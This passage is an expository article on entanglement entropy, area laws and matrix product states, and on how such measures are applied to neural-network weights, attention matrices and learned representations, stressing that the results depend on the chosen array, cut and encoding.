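# Entanglement, separability and area laws as analogies for how neural networks represent things

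## What do separability, entanglement and the area law mean in physics?

Two parts of a quantum system are entangled, roughly, when no separate descriptions of the parts can fully describe the two together. Physicists measure this with a quantity called entanglement entropy and study how it grows as one of the parts gets larger. In many systems, it grows with the size of the part's boundary rather than with its volume, a pattern called an area law.

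These statements rest on ordinary linear algebra, which applies to any array of numbers with several indices, and neural networks contain many such arrays. *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) showed that the function computed by one type of image-recognition network has the same algebraic form as the quantum state of many particles. Other researchers have applied the same measures to training data, to the learned numbers inside networks and to what networks compute from an input. Calling a network "entangled" means only that a chosen array does not factorise across a chosen division of its indices. It does not imply any quantum behaviour in the network, which runs on ordinary chips.

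### Joint states and the Schmidt decomposition

A qubit is the smallest quantum system. It has two basic configurations, 0 and 1, and its state is a vector of two numbers called amplitudes. Their squared magnitudes are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1, so they add up to 1. Amplitudes can be complex, but real ones are enough to explain entanglement between two qubits. Two qubits have four configurations (00, 01, 10 and 11), so their state needs four amplitudes, and the state of N qubits needs 2^N. *Machine Learning Meets Quantum Physics* (Das Sarma, Deng and Duan, 2019) estimates that simulating 30 qubits takes tens of gigabytes of memory and simulating 50 takes tens of petabytes.

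If one qubit has the state a = (a₀, a₁) and another has the state b = (b₀, b₁), their tensor product, a ⊗ b, is the array whose entry at position (i, j) is aᵢbⱼ. A joint state of this form is called a product state. We can check whether a two-qubit state has this form by arranging its four amplitudes in a 2×2 matrix, with the first qubit's configuration choosing the row and the second's choosing the column. For a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.8, 0.6), the rows are (0.48, 0.36) and (0.64, 0.48). Even though no entry is zero, the lower row is 4/3 times the upper one, so the matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row.

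The singular value decomposition turns this check into a measurement. It rewrites any matrix M as a sum

M = λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors u are orthogonal to one another and of length 1, the vectors v likewise, and the singular values λ are never negative. For a state with two parts, physicists call this sum the Schmidt decomposition, and the number of non-zero λ the Schmidt rank. Because the squared amplitudes add up to 1, the squared singular values do too, and one can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy:

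S = −Σ λₖ² log₂ λₖ²

This is the entanglement entropy, measured in bits. Much of the physics literature uses natural logarithms instead, which give the entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The product state above has one non-zero singular value, 1, so its entropy is 0.

A Bell state has amplitude 1/√2 on 00 and on 11, and zero on the other two configurations. Its matrix has rows (1/√2, 0) and (0, 1/√2), which no choice of a and b can reproduce. Both singular values equal 1/√2, so their squares are both ½ and the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two qubits can have.

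States can have degrees of entanglement between those of a product state and the Bell state. A state with amplitude √0.9 on 00 and √0.1 on 11 has Schmidt rank 2, like the Bell state, but its entropy is only 0.47 bits. The rank counts the terms, while the entropy also depends on their sizes. This difference matters with numerical data, because a little noise added to the matrix of a product state raises its rank to 2 but hardly changes its entropy. Levine and colleagues also list the distance from the state to the nearest product state as a measure. For a normalised state, this distance is √(1 − λ₁²), where λ₁ is the largest singular value.

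With more than two qubits, we first divide them into two groups, and this division is called a cut, or bipartition. All configurations of one group label the rows, all configurations of the other label the columns, and the remaining steps are the same as for two qubits. The entropy depends on the cut. Suppose qubits 1 and 2 form a Bell state and qubits 3 and 4 form another. The entropy is 0 across the cut between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, but 2 bits across the cut between {1, 3} and {2, 4}, because that cut splits both pairs.

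Entanglement entropy can be nonzero even when the exact state is known. Someone with a full description of a Bell state lacks no information about the pair, yet either qubit taken alone behaves like a fair coin toss. Eisert, Cramer and Plenio (2008) stress in *Area laws for the entanglement entropy* that in classical physics, by contrast, entropy always reflects ignorance of the exact state.

### Mixed states and coins that always agree

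So far every state has been pure, meaning that one array of amplitudes describes it completely. A mixed state is a probability distribution over pure states, written as a matrix ρ called the density matrix. Ordinary randomness is a special case. Separability is defined differently for mixed states. A mixed state is separable if it can be written as a probabilistic mixture of product states, and entangled otherwise.

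Consider two coins that always land the same way, both heads half of the time and both tails the other half. They are perfectly correlated. They are also separable, because "heads, heads" and "tails, tails" are both product states and the coins merely mix them. The entropy of one coin is 1 bit, the same as for one half of a Bell state, and the same again as for a coin that has nothing to do with any other. So the entropy of a part, which measures entanglement exactly when the whole is pure, stops doing so when the whole is mixed. Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, give this as the reason for turning to mutual information when the object of study is a data set:

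I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

Here S(AB) is the entropy of the two parts together, and for classical data S is the familiar Shannon entropy of a probability distribution.

| Pair | Entropy of one part (bits) | Entropy of the pair | Mutual information | Entangled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product state of two qubits | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Two unrelated fair coins | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Two coins that always agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
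| Bell state | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

For a pure state, the mutual information is always twice the entanglement entropy, which is why the last row has a 2. Two classical coins can never share more than 1 bit. Qubits can also be measured in ways other than "0 or 1", which reveals another difference between the Bell state and the coins. If both halves of a Bell state undergo the same rotated measurement, with outcomes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the results still agree every time, whereas two qubits prepared like the coins, as 00 or 11 at random, give unrelated results.

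A singular value decomposition can make ordinary correlation look like entanglement. The probabilities of the agreeing coins form a 2×2 table with rows (½, 0) and (0, ½). Rescaling the table so that the squares of its entries add up to 1 gives the same numbers as the Bell matrix. Its decomposition therefore has two equal singular values and gives an "entanglement entropy" of 1 bit for a pair of coins. This correctly shows that the table does not factorise, but it cannot show whether the entries are amplitudes or probabilities, which depends on the physical system they describe.

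*Area laws in quantum systems* (Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues, 2007) relies on two properties that make mutual information a good general measure of correlation. First, it is zero exactly when the joint state factorises into its two parts, A and B. Second, for any measurement on A and any measurement on B, the mutual information is at least half the square of the correlation between their results, in suitably normalised units, so it detects any such correlation. An ordinary correlation coefficient, by contrast, can be zero even when two variables depend strongly on each other.

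### Area, logarithmic and volume laws

Physicists mostly apply these measures to lattices, which are regular arrangements of sites with a small quantum system on each. A Hamiltonian assigns energies to the states of the lattice, and it is local if each of its terms involves only nearby sites. The ground state is the state with the lowest energy. The Hamiltonian is gapped if the difference between the two lowest energy levels does not shrink to zero as the lattice grows.

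Take a region A and let b be the number of its sites that have a neighbour outside. The entanglement entropy obeys an area law if it grows no faster than the boundary:

S(A) ≤ constant × b

In two dimensions, an area law means that the entropy of a square block of side L grows like L, while the number of sites grows like L². On a line, a block has two end sites however long it is, so the entropy levels off at a constant. Bell pairs between neighbours give the simplest example, because only pairs with one site inside the block and one outside contribute to its entropy.

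One-dimensional systems at a critical point, the kind of phase transition at which correlations extend over all distances, break the area law, though only slightly. For a block of length l, a calculation from conformal field theory, which describes such systems on large scales, gives

S = (c/3) log₂(l/a) + constant

In this formula, a is the lattice spacing and c, the central charge, is a number that characterises the type of transition. It is ½ for the Ising model of magnetism and 1 for free bosons. With c = 1, each doubling of the block adds a third of a bit of entropy. Eisert and colleagues report that close to the critical point, but not at it, the correlation length (the distance over which correlations persist) replaces l in the formula, and the entropy stops growing.

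Most states look like neither. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, asked what entropy to expect from a pure state picked entirely at random. If the smaller part has m configurations and the larger part n, the average for large m and n is

S ≈ ln m − m/(2n) nats

The largest possible value is ln m, so a random state falls short of it by less than half a nat. For 20 qubits cut into 10 and 10, the formula gives about 9.3 bits out of 10; for a block of 5 among the 20, it gives 5 bits less a thousandth or so. Since ln m is proportional to the number of sites in the smaller part, this is a volume law. Page also guessed an exact expression,

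S = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(mn) − (m − 1)/(2n)

which for two qubits comes to 1/3 of a nat, about half a bit. He had checked it only for m up to 5. Other authors later proved it, as *Average Entropy of a Subsystem from its Average Tsallis Entropy* notes.

States that obey an area law are therefore rare among all possible states, so physicists computing ground states narrow their search to states with little entanglement.

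### Matrix product states

The usual way to conduct that search on a line is to write the state as a chain of small arrays. Give each site j a set of D×D matrices, one matrix for each of its d configurations. The amplitude of a configuration i₁, i₂, …, i_N of the whole line is then

trace( A₁[i₁] A₂[i₂] … A_N[i_N] )

that is, one picks the matrix that belongs to each site's configuration, multiplies them in order and sums the diagonal. (On a line with open ends, the matrices at the two ends shrink to a row and a column, and the product is already a single number.) A state in this form is a matrix product state, and D is its bond dimension. It takes about N × d × D² numbers in place of d^N. For 50 qubits and D = 32 that is some 100,000 numbers instead of 10¹⁵.

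The matrix product form limits the entropy. If an open line is cut at one link, multiplying the matrices to the left of the cut gives a row of D numbers for each configuration of the left part, and multiplying those to the right gives a column of D numbers for each configuration of the right part. Every amplitude is one such row times one such column, so the amplitude matrix across the cut is a matrix with D columns times a matrix with D rows, and its rank is at most D. This means at most D of the squared Schmidt values are nonzero. They sum to 1, and their entropy is highest, at log₂ D, when all D are equal. A block in the middle of the line has a link at each end, which gives the bound 2 log₂ D that Eisert and colleagues state. Every matrix product state whose bond dimension stays fixed therefore obeys an area law.

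The bound also means that a state with S bits of entropy across a cut needs a bond dimension D of at least 2^S. The 50-qubit chain with D = 32 can have at most 5 bits of entropy across a cut. A random state of 50 qubits has about 24.3 bits across the middle, so it would need a D of at least about 20 million. Any state can be written exactly in matrix product form if D can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, so the form restricts which states are possible only when D is limited.

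However, low entropy does not guarantee a low bond dimension, because a long tail of tiny Schmidt values adds little to the entropy but still counts towards the rank. In *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems*, Hastings (2007) remarks that earlier constructions of matrix product approximations needed a bound on the Rényi entropy, a variant that can give such tails more weight. He uses the energy gap to overcome this difficulty.

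According to *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013), the same object appeared independently several times: in mathematical physics as finitely correlated states, in a numerical method that Steve White devised for condensed-matter physics, and in mathematics as the tensor train. Machine-learning papers mostly call it the tensor train.

### An area law is not a rate of decay

An area law concerns the total dependence between a region and everything outside it, at all distances combined. Readers new to area laws often mistake them for statements about how fast correlations fade with distance, which concern the dependence between two single sites.

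A toy model from Wolf and colleagues shows how the decay of correlations relates to the area law. Every qubit on a line forms an entangled pair with one other, and the probability that its partner sits at distance x is f(x). Correlations between two sites then fall off like f(x). A pair of length x can straddle a given cut in x different positions, so the average number of pairs straddling the cut is the sum of x·f(x) over all distances. If f falls exponentially or like 1/x³, the sum converges and an area law holds. If f falls like 1/x², the sum grows like the logarithm of the block's length, and if f falls like 1/x^1.5, it grows like the square root of the length, so the area law fails in both cases. Power-law correlations are therefore compatible with an area law, a logarithmic law or faster growth. Lu and colleagues make the same point for classical probability distributions with their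 own toy model.

Such mismatches also occur in real systems. Certain critical lattices of bosons in two or more dimensions obey an area law even though their correlations decay only as a power of distance. Gapped chains with long-range interactions can have entropy that grows logarithmically.

More surprisingly, correlations may decay exponentially, or hardly exist, while the entropy is large. A simple argument seems to rule this out. Suppose a buffer B, thicker than the correlation length, separates a region A from everything further out, C. If A and C are uncorrelated, A can be entangled only with B, so its entropy must be small because B is small. This argument wrongly assumes that if local measurements detect no correlation between A and C, their joint state must be close to a product state. Brandão and Horodecki (2013), in *Entanglement Area Law from Exponential Decay of Correlations*,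 explain that in a random pure state with a small B, separate measurements on A and C detect no appreciable correlation, yet the joint state of A and C is far from a product. Quantum information theorists call such states data-hiding states.

### What the theorems establish

On a line, the intuition can nevertheless be rescued at a cost in assumptions. Hastings proved in 2007 that the ground state obeys an area law if the interactions have finite range and bounded strength, the ground state is unique, and there is a gap. His ceiling on the entropy across any cut is

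S ≤ c₀ · ξ′ ln(ξ′) · ln(d) · 2^(ξ′ ln d)

with c₀ a constant, d the number of configurations per site and ξ′ a length that grows as the gap shrinks. The length of the line does not appear in it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the entropy across some cut exceeds the ceiling. Hastings shows that two adjacent blocks of length l near this cut must then share mutual information of at least about l/ξ′. The entropy of the combined block, of length 2l, is therefore less than twice the entropy of one block by about that amount, so the entropy per site drops by a fixed step each time the length doubles. The entropy per site starts at no more than ln d, so after a number of doublings proportional to ξ′ ln d it would be negative, which is impossible. This number of doublings also produces the exponential in the ceiling. Hastings calls the ceiling's growth surprisingly rapid, since one might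 have expected the entropy to rise in proportion to the correlation length.

*On Hastings factorization for quantum many-body systems in the infinite volume setting* (2024) extends the area law to one-dimensional systems other than chains of spins. The higher-dimensional case is less settled. *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014) called it arguably the most important open question in the field, and the two-dimensional proofs that Lu and colleagues could cite in 2021 all required further conditions.

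Brandão and Horodecki dropped the Hamiltonian altogether. Their theorem takes any pure state on a line and assumes that for every two regions separated by l sites, the strongest correlation that measurements on them can find is at most 2^(−l/ξ). The entropy of any unbroken block X then satisfies

S(X) ≤ c · exp(c′ ξ log ξ)

with universal constants c and c′. Data-hiding states do not contradict this, because they hide their correlations only for some choices of regions. Divide a random state differently, so that the outer region is larger than the other two together, and strong correlations appear. The proof turns this observation into a general principle. If a distant region has more entropy than the buffer, then a suitable measurement leaves it sharing highly entangled pairs with the region on the other side, and those would show up as long-range correlation. The assumption covers whole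 regions, not just single sites, and it is much stronger than a decaying two-point function. (A longer version of the proof, *Exponential Decay of Correlations Implies Area Law* (2012), requires the decay only beyond some starting distance.) Nobody who has measured correlations between pairs of sites alone has checked it.

For neural networks and the data they learn, the result of Wolf and colleagues matters more than either of these, because it includes systems with no quantum mechanics in them. It concerns thermal equilibrium with short-range interactions. In the classical case, once the state of A's boundary sites is known, the interior of A tells nothing further about the outside. All the mutual information therefore passes through the boundary, and with b boundary sites

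I(A:B) ≤ b log d

The quantum case needs a different argument. A thermal state has the lowest free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy, of all states. Compare it with the product of its own two halves. Within A and within B the energies agree, so the two states differ in energy only through the interactions across the boundary, and their difference in entropy is exactly the mutual information. For interactions between pairs of sites it follows that

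I(A:B) ≤ 2β‖h‖ b

where β is the inverse temperature and ‖h‖ the strength of the interaction. As the temperature falls this ceiling rises without limit, which leaves room for the logarithmic law at zero temperature.

The same paper also establishes the link between decaying correlations and area laws that the simple argument was meant to provide. It defines the correlation length as the thickness of buffer that halves the mutual information between a region and everything beyond the buffer. If that length is finite, an area law follows in any dimension. The converse does not hold, since some critical systems also obey an area law.

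An area law for mutual information is therefore not evidence of anything quantum, since even an ordinary magnet at room temperature has one. The theorem requires equilibrium, however. *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* (2013) describes a system that settles into a steady state without reaching equilibrium, and there the law fails. The theorem doesn't apply to English prose or photographs, which have no short-range Hamiltonian or temperature, so we have to measure how their mutual information scales.

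### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function built in layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector by a matrix and then applies a simple non-linear operation to each entry of the result. The numbers in the matrices are called weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The vectors that the layers compute from a given input are called activations.

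Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its result to them. The running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes a query vector, and for each position it can receive information from, a key vector and a value vector. The network takes the dot product of the query with each key, then rescales these products so that they are positive and sum to 1. The results are the coefficients in a weighted average of the values, and the layer adds a transformed version of that average to the residual stream. The coefficients form the attention matrix, which has one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it. Unlike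 the network's weights, this matrix is different for every text.

A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to a trained network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb. The probe is not part of the network. If it predicts well on new inputs, the property can be read from the activations with a weighted sum. This does not show that the network uses the property. Testing that requires intervening on the activations.

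## What must be chosen before a neural network can be called entangled?

A physicist who asks whether two qubits are entangled already has an array (the amplitudes) and a cut (one qubit on each side). Someone who asks the same about a neural network has neither and must choose both. Most applications then follow one recipe:

1. Choose an array of numbers with several indices, or a list of numbers that one can rearrange into such an array.
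2. Choose a cut that divides the indices into two groups, and write the array as the corresponding matrix.
3. Rescale the entries so that their squares add up to 1.
4. Find the singular values and take the entropy of their squares.

The last two steps are arithmetic, except that if the entries are probabilities, one can take their square roots before rescaling. The result depends on the array, the cut and this choice.

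### The arrays in use

*Entanglement Entropy of Target Functions for Image Classification and Convolutional Neural Network* (Zhang, 2017) uses the values of a function that assigns a number to every black-and-white image. There are 2^N such images with N pixels, so the function is a list of 2^N numbers, with one two-valued index per pixel. Levine and colleagues use the coefficients with which their network combines features of image patches. With N patches and M features per patch, these coefficients form an array with M^N entries. The network doesn't store them, because each is a polynomial in the network's much smaller set of weights.

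In *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the matrices of changes that further training makes to a model's weights and the attention matrices that the model computes from a text. A matrix has only two indices, so they split each dimension into its prime factors. For example, 2048 is 2¹¹, so the row number in a matrix with 2048 rows can be written as eleven binary digits, and each digit is one site on a line.

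Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues study predictive vectors, which summarise everything in a context that helps to predict what follows, in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). In the simplest case, a predictive vector lists the probability of each hidden state of the process that generates the data. If that process has several parts, each hidden state combines one state from each part, and the vector has one index per part.

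| Array | What the indices label | The dependence is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Values of a function on all inputs | Pixels or token positions | The function is one function of region A times one function of region B |
| Probabilities of all sequences | Positions in the sequence | The two stretches of the sequence are independent |
| Weight matrix | Inputs and outputs of a layer | Every output is a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs |
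| Attention matrix | Receiving and supplying positions | Every position uses the same attention coefficients |
| Predictive vector | Parts of the process behind the data | The parts are independent, given the context |

The entropy of a function's values is zero only when the function is a product of separate functions of each input, so a sum usually has nonzero entropy. Let f(a, b) = a + b, where a and b are 0 or 1. Most people would say that the two inputs do not interact, because each contributes separately. But the matrix of values has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), which are not multiples of each other, and its entropy is 0.19 bits. The exponentials of the same values do factorise, since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. Zhang gives logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the pixels, as an example of zero entropy. This is true of the exponential of the weighted sum, but not of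 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) that logistic regression usually outputs. Adding a constant can also change the entropy. If 10 is added to every value of a + b, the entropy falls to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

For a weight matrix cut between inputs and outputs, high entropy means that the layer passes on many directions with similar strength. A layer that copies 2048 inputs to 2048 outputs unchanged has equal singular values, so its entropy is the maximum, 11 bits. A matrix of independent random numbers comes close to this maximum. Chen and colleagues found that the entropies of a random 2048 × 2048 matrix closely follow Page's formula for random quantum states, which gives about 10.3 bits at this cut. High entropy alone therefore does not show that training has put any structure in the weights.

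Attention matrices are easy to misread in the same way, because high entropy does not prove that the tokens influence one another strongly. If each position attends only to itself, no information moves between tokens, yet the matrix has equal singular values and therefore the highest possible entropy. At the other extreme, a rank-one attention matrix must have identical rows, because each row sums to 1. In a typical language model, positions receive information only from themselves and earlier positions, so the rows can be identical only if every position attends entirely to the first token.

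### Amplitudes or probabilities

Suppose two binary variables have the joint probabilities

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

so that they agree 80% of the time. There are at least three ways to put a number on their dependence.

| Method | Squared singular values after rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Not used | 0.278 bits |
| Entropy with amplitudes √p | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.469 bits |
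| Entropy of the table itself, rescaled | 0.735 and 0.265 | 0.834 bits |

All three methods give zero for exactly the same tables, because a table of probabilities factorises if and only if the table of their square roots does. For other tables, the methods give different amounts of dependence and sometimes rank two tables differently. For example, a table with 0.98 and 0.02 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has more mutual information than one with 0.3 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere (0.141 bits against 0.029). If we rescale the tables themselves, the second has far more entropy (0.235 bits against 0.005), because squaring the probabilities makes rare events almost disappear. Comparisons between data sets or networks are therefore meaningful only if they use the same encoding throughout.

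Using √p at least has a clear interpretation. Squared amplitudes are probabilities (the Born rule), so measuring a state with amplitudes √p reproduces the original table. The state's entanglement entropy is never lower than the table's mutual information, because the outcomes of measuring the two halves of a pure state can't share more information than that entropy.

Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019), in *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, explain what the extra entropy measures. They cut sequences into a beginning and an ending and compare two quantum versions of the same probabilities. One is the pure state with amplitudes √p. The other is a mixed state whose density matrix has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To describe the beginnings alone, one computes a reduced density matrix from each. For the mixed state, this just gives the ordinary probabilities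 of the beginnings. For the pure state, those probabilities again appear on the diagonal, but the entry for two different beginnings a and a′ is

Σ_b √( p(a, b) p(a′, b) )

where the sum runs over all endings b. The entry is zero if the two beginnings share no ending, and is largest if the same endings follow both in the same proportions. It thus records how interchangeable the beginnings are, which the separate probabilities of beginnings and endings do not show.

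In the 80% example, the reduced density matrix has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Its eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.1, are the squared singular values in the table above. If B had the same distribution for both values of A, both 0.4 entries would rise to 0.5 and the entropy would fall to zero.

Bradley and colleagues argue that one can rebuild the whole pure state from the reduced density matrices of its two halves by pairing eigenvectors that have the same eigenvalue. But eigenvectors are determined only up to their sign, so one also needs to know the signs in the pairing. If we exchange the 0.4s and the 0.1s in the example, so that the variables now disagree 80% of the time, both reduced density matrices stay the same.

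Signs also matter when a model learns amplitudes directly. *Tensor network language model* (2017), for example, assigns an amplitude to each sequence of symbols and squares it to get a probability. Suppose the amplitudes of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are ½, ½, ½ and −½. Every outcome then has probability ¼, as with two independent flips of a fair coin, but the matrix of amplitudes has two equal singular values and an entropy of 1 bit. The model can therefore be "entangled" even when the symbols it generates are independent of each other.

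A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. For such a process, the entries of a predictive vector are already probabilities, so no one has to choose amplitudes. Shai and colleagues therefore define the dependence among the vector's parts as the total correlation, which is the relative entropy of the joint distribution with respect to the product of the parts' distributions. For two parts, this is the mutual information.

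### How the split decides the answer

The four numbers (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2, written in two rows of two, form the matrix of a Bell state, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Swapping the second and fourth numbers changes only their order, but the list becomes (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (0, 0). This is a product state, so its entropy is zero.

A rotation of the four-dimensional space can have the same effect. One such rotation replaces x₁ and x₄ with (x₁ + x₄)/√2 and (x₄ − x₁)/√2, and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged. The vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the product (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0). The rotation preserves lengths and angles, but it mixes coordinates that belong to different parts.

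Rotating each part separately does not change the entanglement. It turns the matrix M into R M Qᵀ, where R rotates the first part and Q the second, and this leaves the singular values unchanged. Zhang's description of entanglement entropy as "basis free" and Chen and colleagues' description of it as "basis-independent" are true only for rotations of this kind.

Stretching one part can change the entropy but not the Schmidt rank. If we multiply the top row of the Bell matrix by 3 and rescale, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, while the rank stays the same. The coefficients that Levine and colleagues analyse multiply features that need only be linearly independent, and features that are not orthonormal stretch the space. The coefficient array therefore has the same rank as the function the network computes, but its exact entropy may differ from the function's unless one first switches to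 orthonormal features.

Physicists have the same freedom in choosing how to split a system. Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd (2004) argue in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced* that the measurements and interactions available to an experimenter determine whether a system with four states consists of two qubits or has no parts.

Their example uses the four Bell states, (00 + 11)/√2, (00 − 11)/√2, (01 + 10)/√2 and (01 − 10)/√2. Two labels identify each state: whether the qubits agree or differ, and whether the sign is plus or minus. An experimenter who can control these labels separately can treat them as the two subsystems, and every Bell state is then a product. This is useful in some designs for quantum computers based on electron spins, where it is easier to control the interaction between two spins than either spin alone.

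Ordinary product states can become entangled in the new split. For example, (00 + 10)/√2 is a product of the two qubits but is maximally entangled between the two labels. The paper instead gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 as examples, but these remain products (00, for instance, is "agree" combined with an equal sum of "plus" and "minus").

Zanardi and colleagues set three conditions under which groups of operations define a split:

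- **Access:** an experimenter can actually carry out the operations in each group.
- **Independence:** operations from different groups commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.
- **Completeness:** the groups together generate every operation on the whole system.

*The entanglement or separability of mixed quantum states* (2012) gives a theorem that independence and completeness are enough to fix mathematically how a system splits into two parts. In *On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems*, Carral, Garay and Vidotto (2023) note another suggestion, that the Hamiltonian, which governs how the system changes, may determine the split.

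In a neural network, the split is clearest when the indices label things that exist before anyone analyses the network, such as pixels or token positions. Zhang relies on this when he divides an image into regions. Activations have no such labels, so a residual-stream vector with 4096 entries could be reshaped into a 64 × 64 matrix or an array with twelve two-valued indices, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer either.

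The axes can be arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply any invertible linear map to a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and undo it in the weights that follow. The model behaves identically, although the coordinates have changed. A rotation can take any vector of length 1 to any other, so we could give the reshaped embedding of a chosen word any entropy from zero to the maximum without changing the model's outputs.

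Activations that pass one by one through a non-linear function have meaningful axes, because a rotation would change what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. The order of the neurons is still arbitrary, since we can renumber them and rearrange the weights to match. But renumbering can change the entropy, as the swap that turned the Bell vector into a product shows. Likewise, when Chen and colleagues turn row numbers into binary digits, reordering the rows or columns can change the entropy at every cut except the one between all the row digits and all the column digits.

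Probes and interventions would be the equivalent of an experimenter's controls. Claiming that activations have two parts would require showing that some edits change only the first part and others change only the second. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) make such edits in *Beliefs in feedback*. However, two properties that can be edited independently need not form a tensor product, since they may just occupy different subspaces.

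### Adding dimensions and multiplying them

There are two standard ways to combine a vector a = (a₀, a₁) with a vector b = (b₀, b₁). The direct sum, a ⊕ b, puts them side by side as (a₀, a₁, b₀, b₁). The tensor product, written as a list, is (a₀b₀, a₀b₁, a₁b₀, a₁b₁). Both have four entries here, but for ten two-entry vectors the direct sum has 20 entries and the tensor product has 1,024.

The neurons of a layer combine by direct sum, so each additional neuron adds one dimension to the activation vector, whereas each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Tensor products appear in the study of networks when an array has an entry for every combination of values of several variables, such as every possible image, sequence or joint hidden state.

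Reshaping an activation vector can confuse the two constructions. Suppose that one pair of neurons holds (1, 0), a second pair holds (0, 1), and each pair represents something different. Concatenating the pairs and rescaling gives (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2, which is the Bell vector. It would count as maximally entangled, even though the two pairs of neurons are completely separate.

The four-neuron example meets Zanardi and colleagues' independence condition, because operations on the first pair of neurons commute with operations on the second. It fails their completeness condition, because these operations can never move anything from one pair to the other and so do not generate every operation on the four neurons. Editing two properties independently is therefore evidence of separate subspaces, not of a tensor product.

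A network could store a belief about several things in factored or joint form. Suppose it tracks two independent yes-or-no facts, with probabilities p and q. A factored representation stores p and q along two directions. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations, such as pq for "both true". These four probabilities must sum to 1, so they can vary in three directions.

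A linear function can recover p and q from the joint form by adding the right entries, but it cannot recover pq from the factored form because that requires multiplication. The factored form also loses information if the facts may be correlated. Two coins that always agree and two unrelated coins have different joint distributions, but p = q = ½ in both cases.

The difference in size between the joint and factored forms grows quickly. Shai and colleagues consider five independent processes with three hidden dimensions each. Their joint predictive vector has 3⁵ = 243 entries and varies in 242 directions, while the factored form needs two directions per process, or ten in total. Because the processes are independent, the joint vectors lie on a curved surface with only ten degrees of freedom, but together they still span all 242 directions. The number of directions in which a trained network's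 activations vary is therefore evidence of which form it uses.

Ehrlich and colleagues extend this comparison to two agents that respond to each other's actions. The second agent's latest action counts as part of its state because the first agent has not yet responded to it. If each agent has three memory states and the second has two possible actions, a joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, while a factored one needs (3 − 1) + (3 × 2 − 1) = 7.

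Any process with two streams of data can provably be produced by two interacting agents, so we learn nothing about data from the fact that it can be described as two interacting parts. A particular split is informative when it reduces the number of dimensions, and merging details of the sequence can undo that reduction.

### What "superposition" and "disentangled" mean elsewhere

In quantum mechanics, a superposition is a weighted sum of states. A single qubit with amplitude 1/√2 on both 0 and 1 is in a superposition, but it cannot be entangled on its own, because it has no parts.

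Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "superposition" differently, to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network responds to, and Elhage and colleagues model each one as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction.

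In one of their small networks, five features share a two-dimensional space. If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72° apart, and a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. The other two features get negative readings. A negative offset followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove all these errors, but it also weakens the true signal. The scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three.

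This kind of superposition requires no cut and no tensor product. The features add, as in a direct sum, except that their directions overlap because the space has too few dimensions for them all to be orthogonal. We cannot infer from it whether any joint array factorises.

"Disentangled" also has its own meaning in machine learning. A representation is disentangled if it keeps underlying factors apart, for example by giving an object's shape and colour separate subspaces. Ehrlich and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe beliefs about different agents as lying in separate subspaces of the residual stream. The "fractured entangled representation hypothesis", which claims that trained networks may be badly organised inside, also takes its name from this usage, not from physics.

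A representation can be unentangled in the physicist's sense without being disentangled in the machine-learning sense. Suppose a network stores two independent beliefs jointly, as the four products of p and 1 − p with q and 1 − q. The array of products factorises exactly, so its entanglement entropy is zero. But changing p alters all four numbers (unless q is 0 or 1), so neither belief has its own coordinates. If the network stored the two beliefs in separate coordinates, they would be disentangled, but reshaping those coordinates into a matrix could produce any entanglement entropy up to the maximum.

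## How much dependence between parts of an input can a network express?

The separation rank of a function measures how far it is from treating two groups of its inputs independently. It is the smallest number R for which one can write

f(A, B) = g₁(A)h₁(B) + g₂(A)h₂(B) + … + g_R(A)h_R(B)

where A and B are the two groups and the g's and h's can be any functions. If the inputs take finitely many values, it is the Schmidt rank of the table of f's values. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) describes it as a common measure in numerical analysis.

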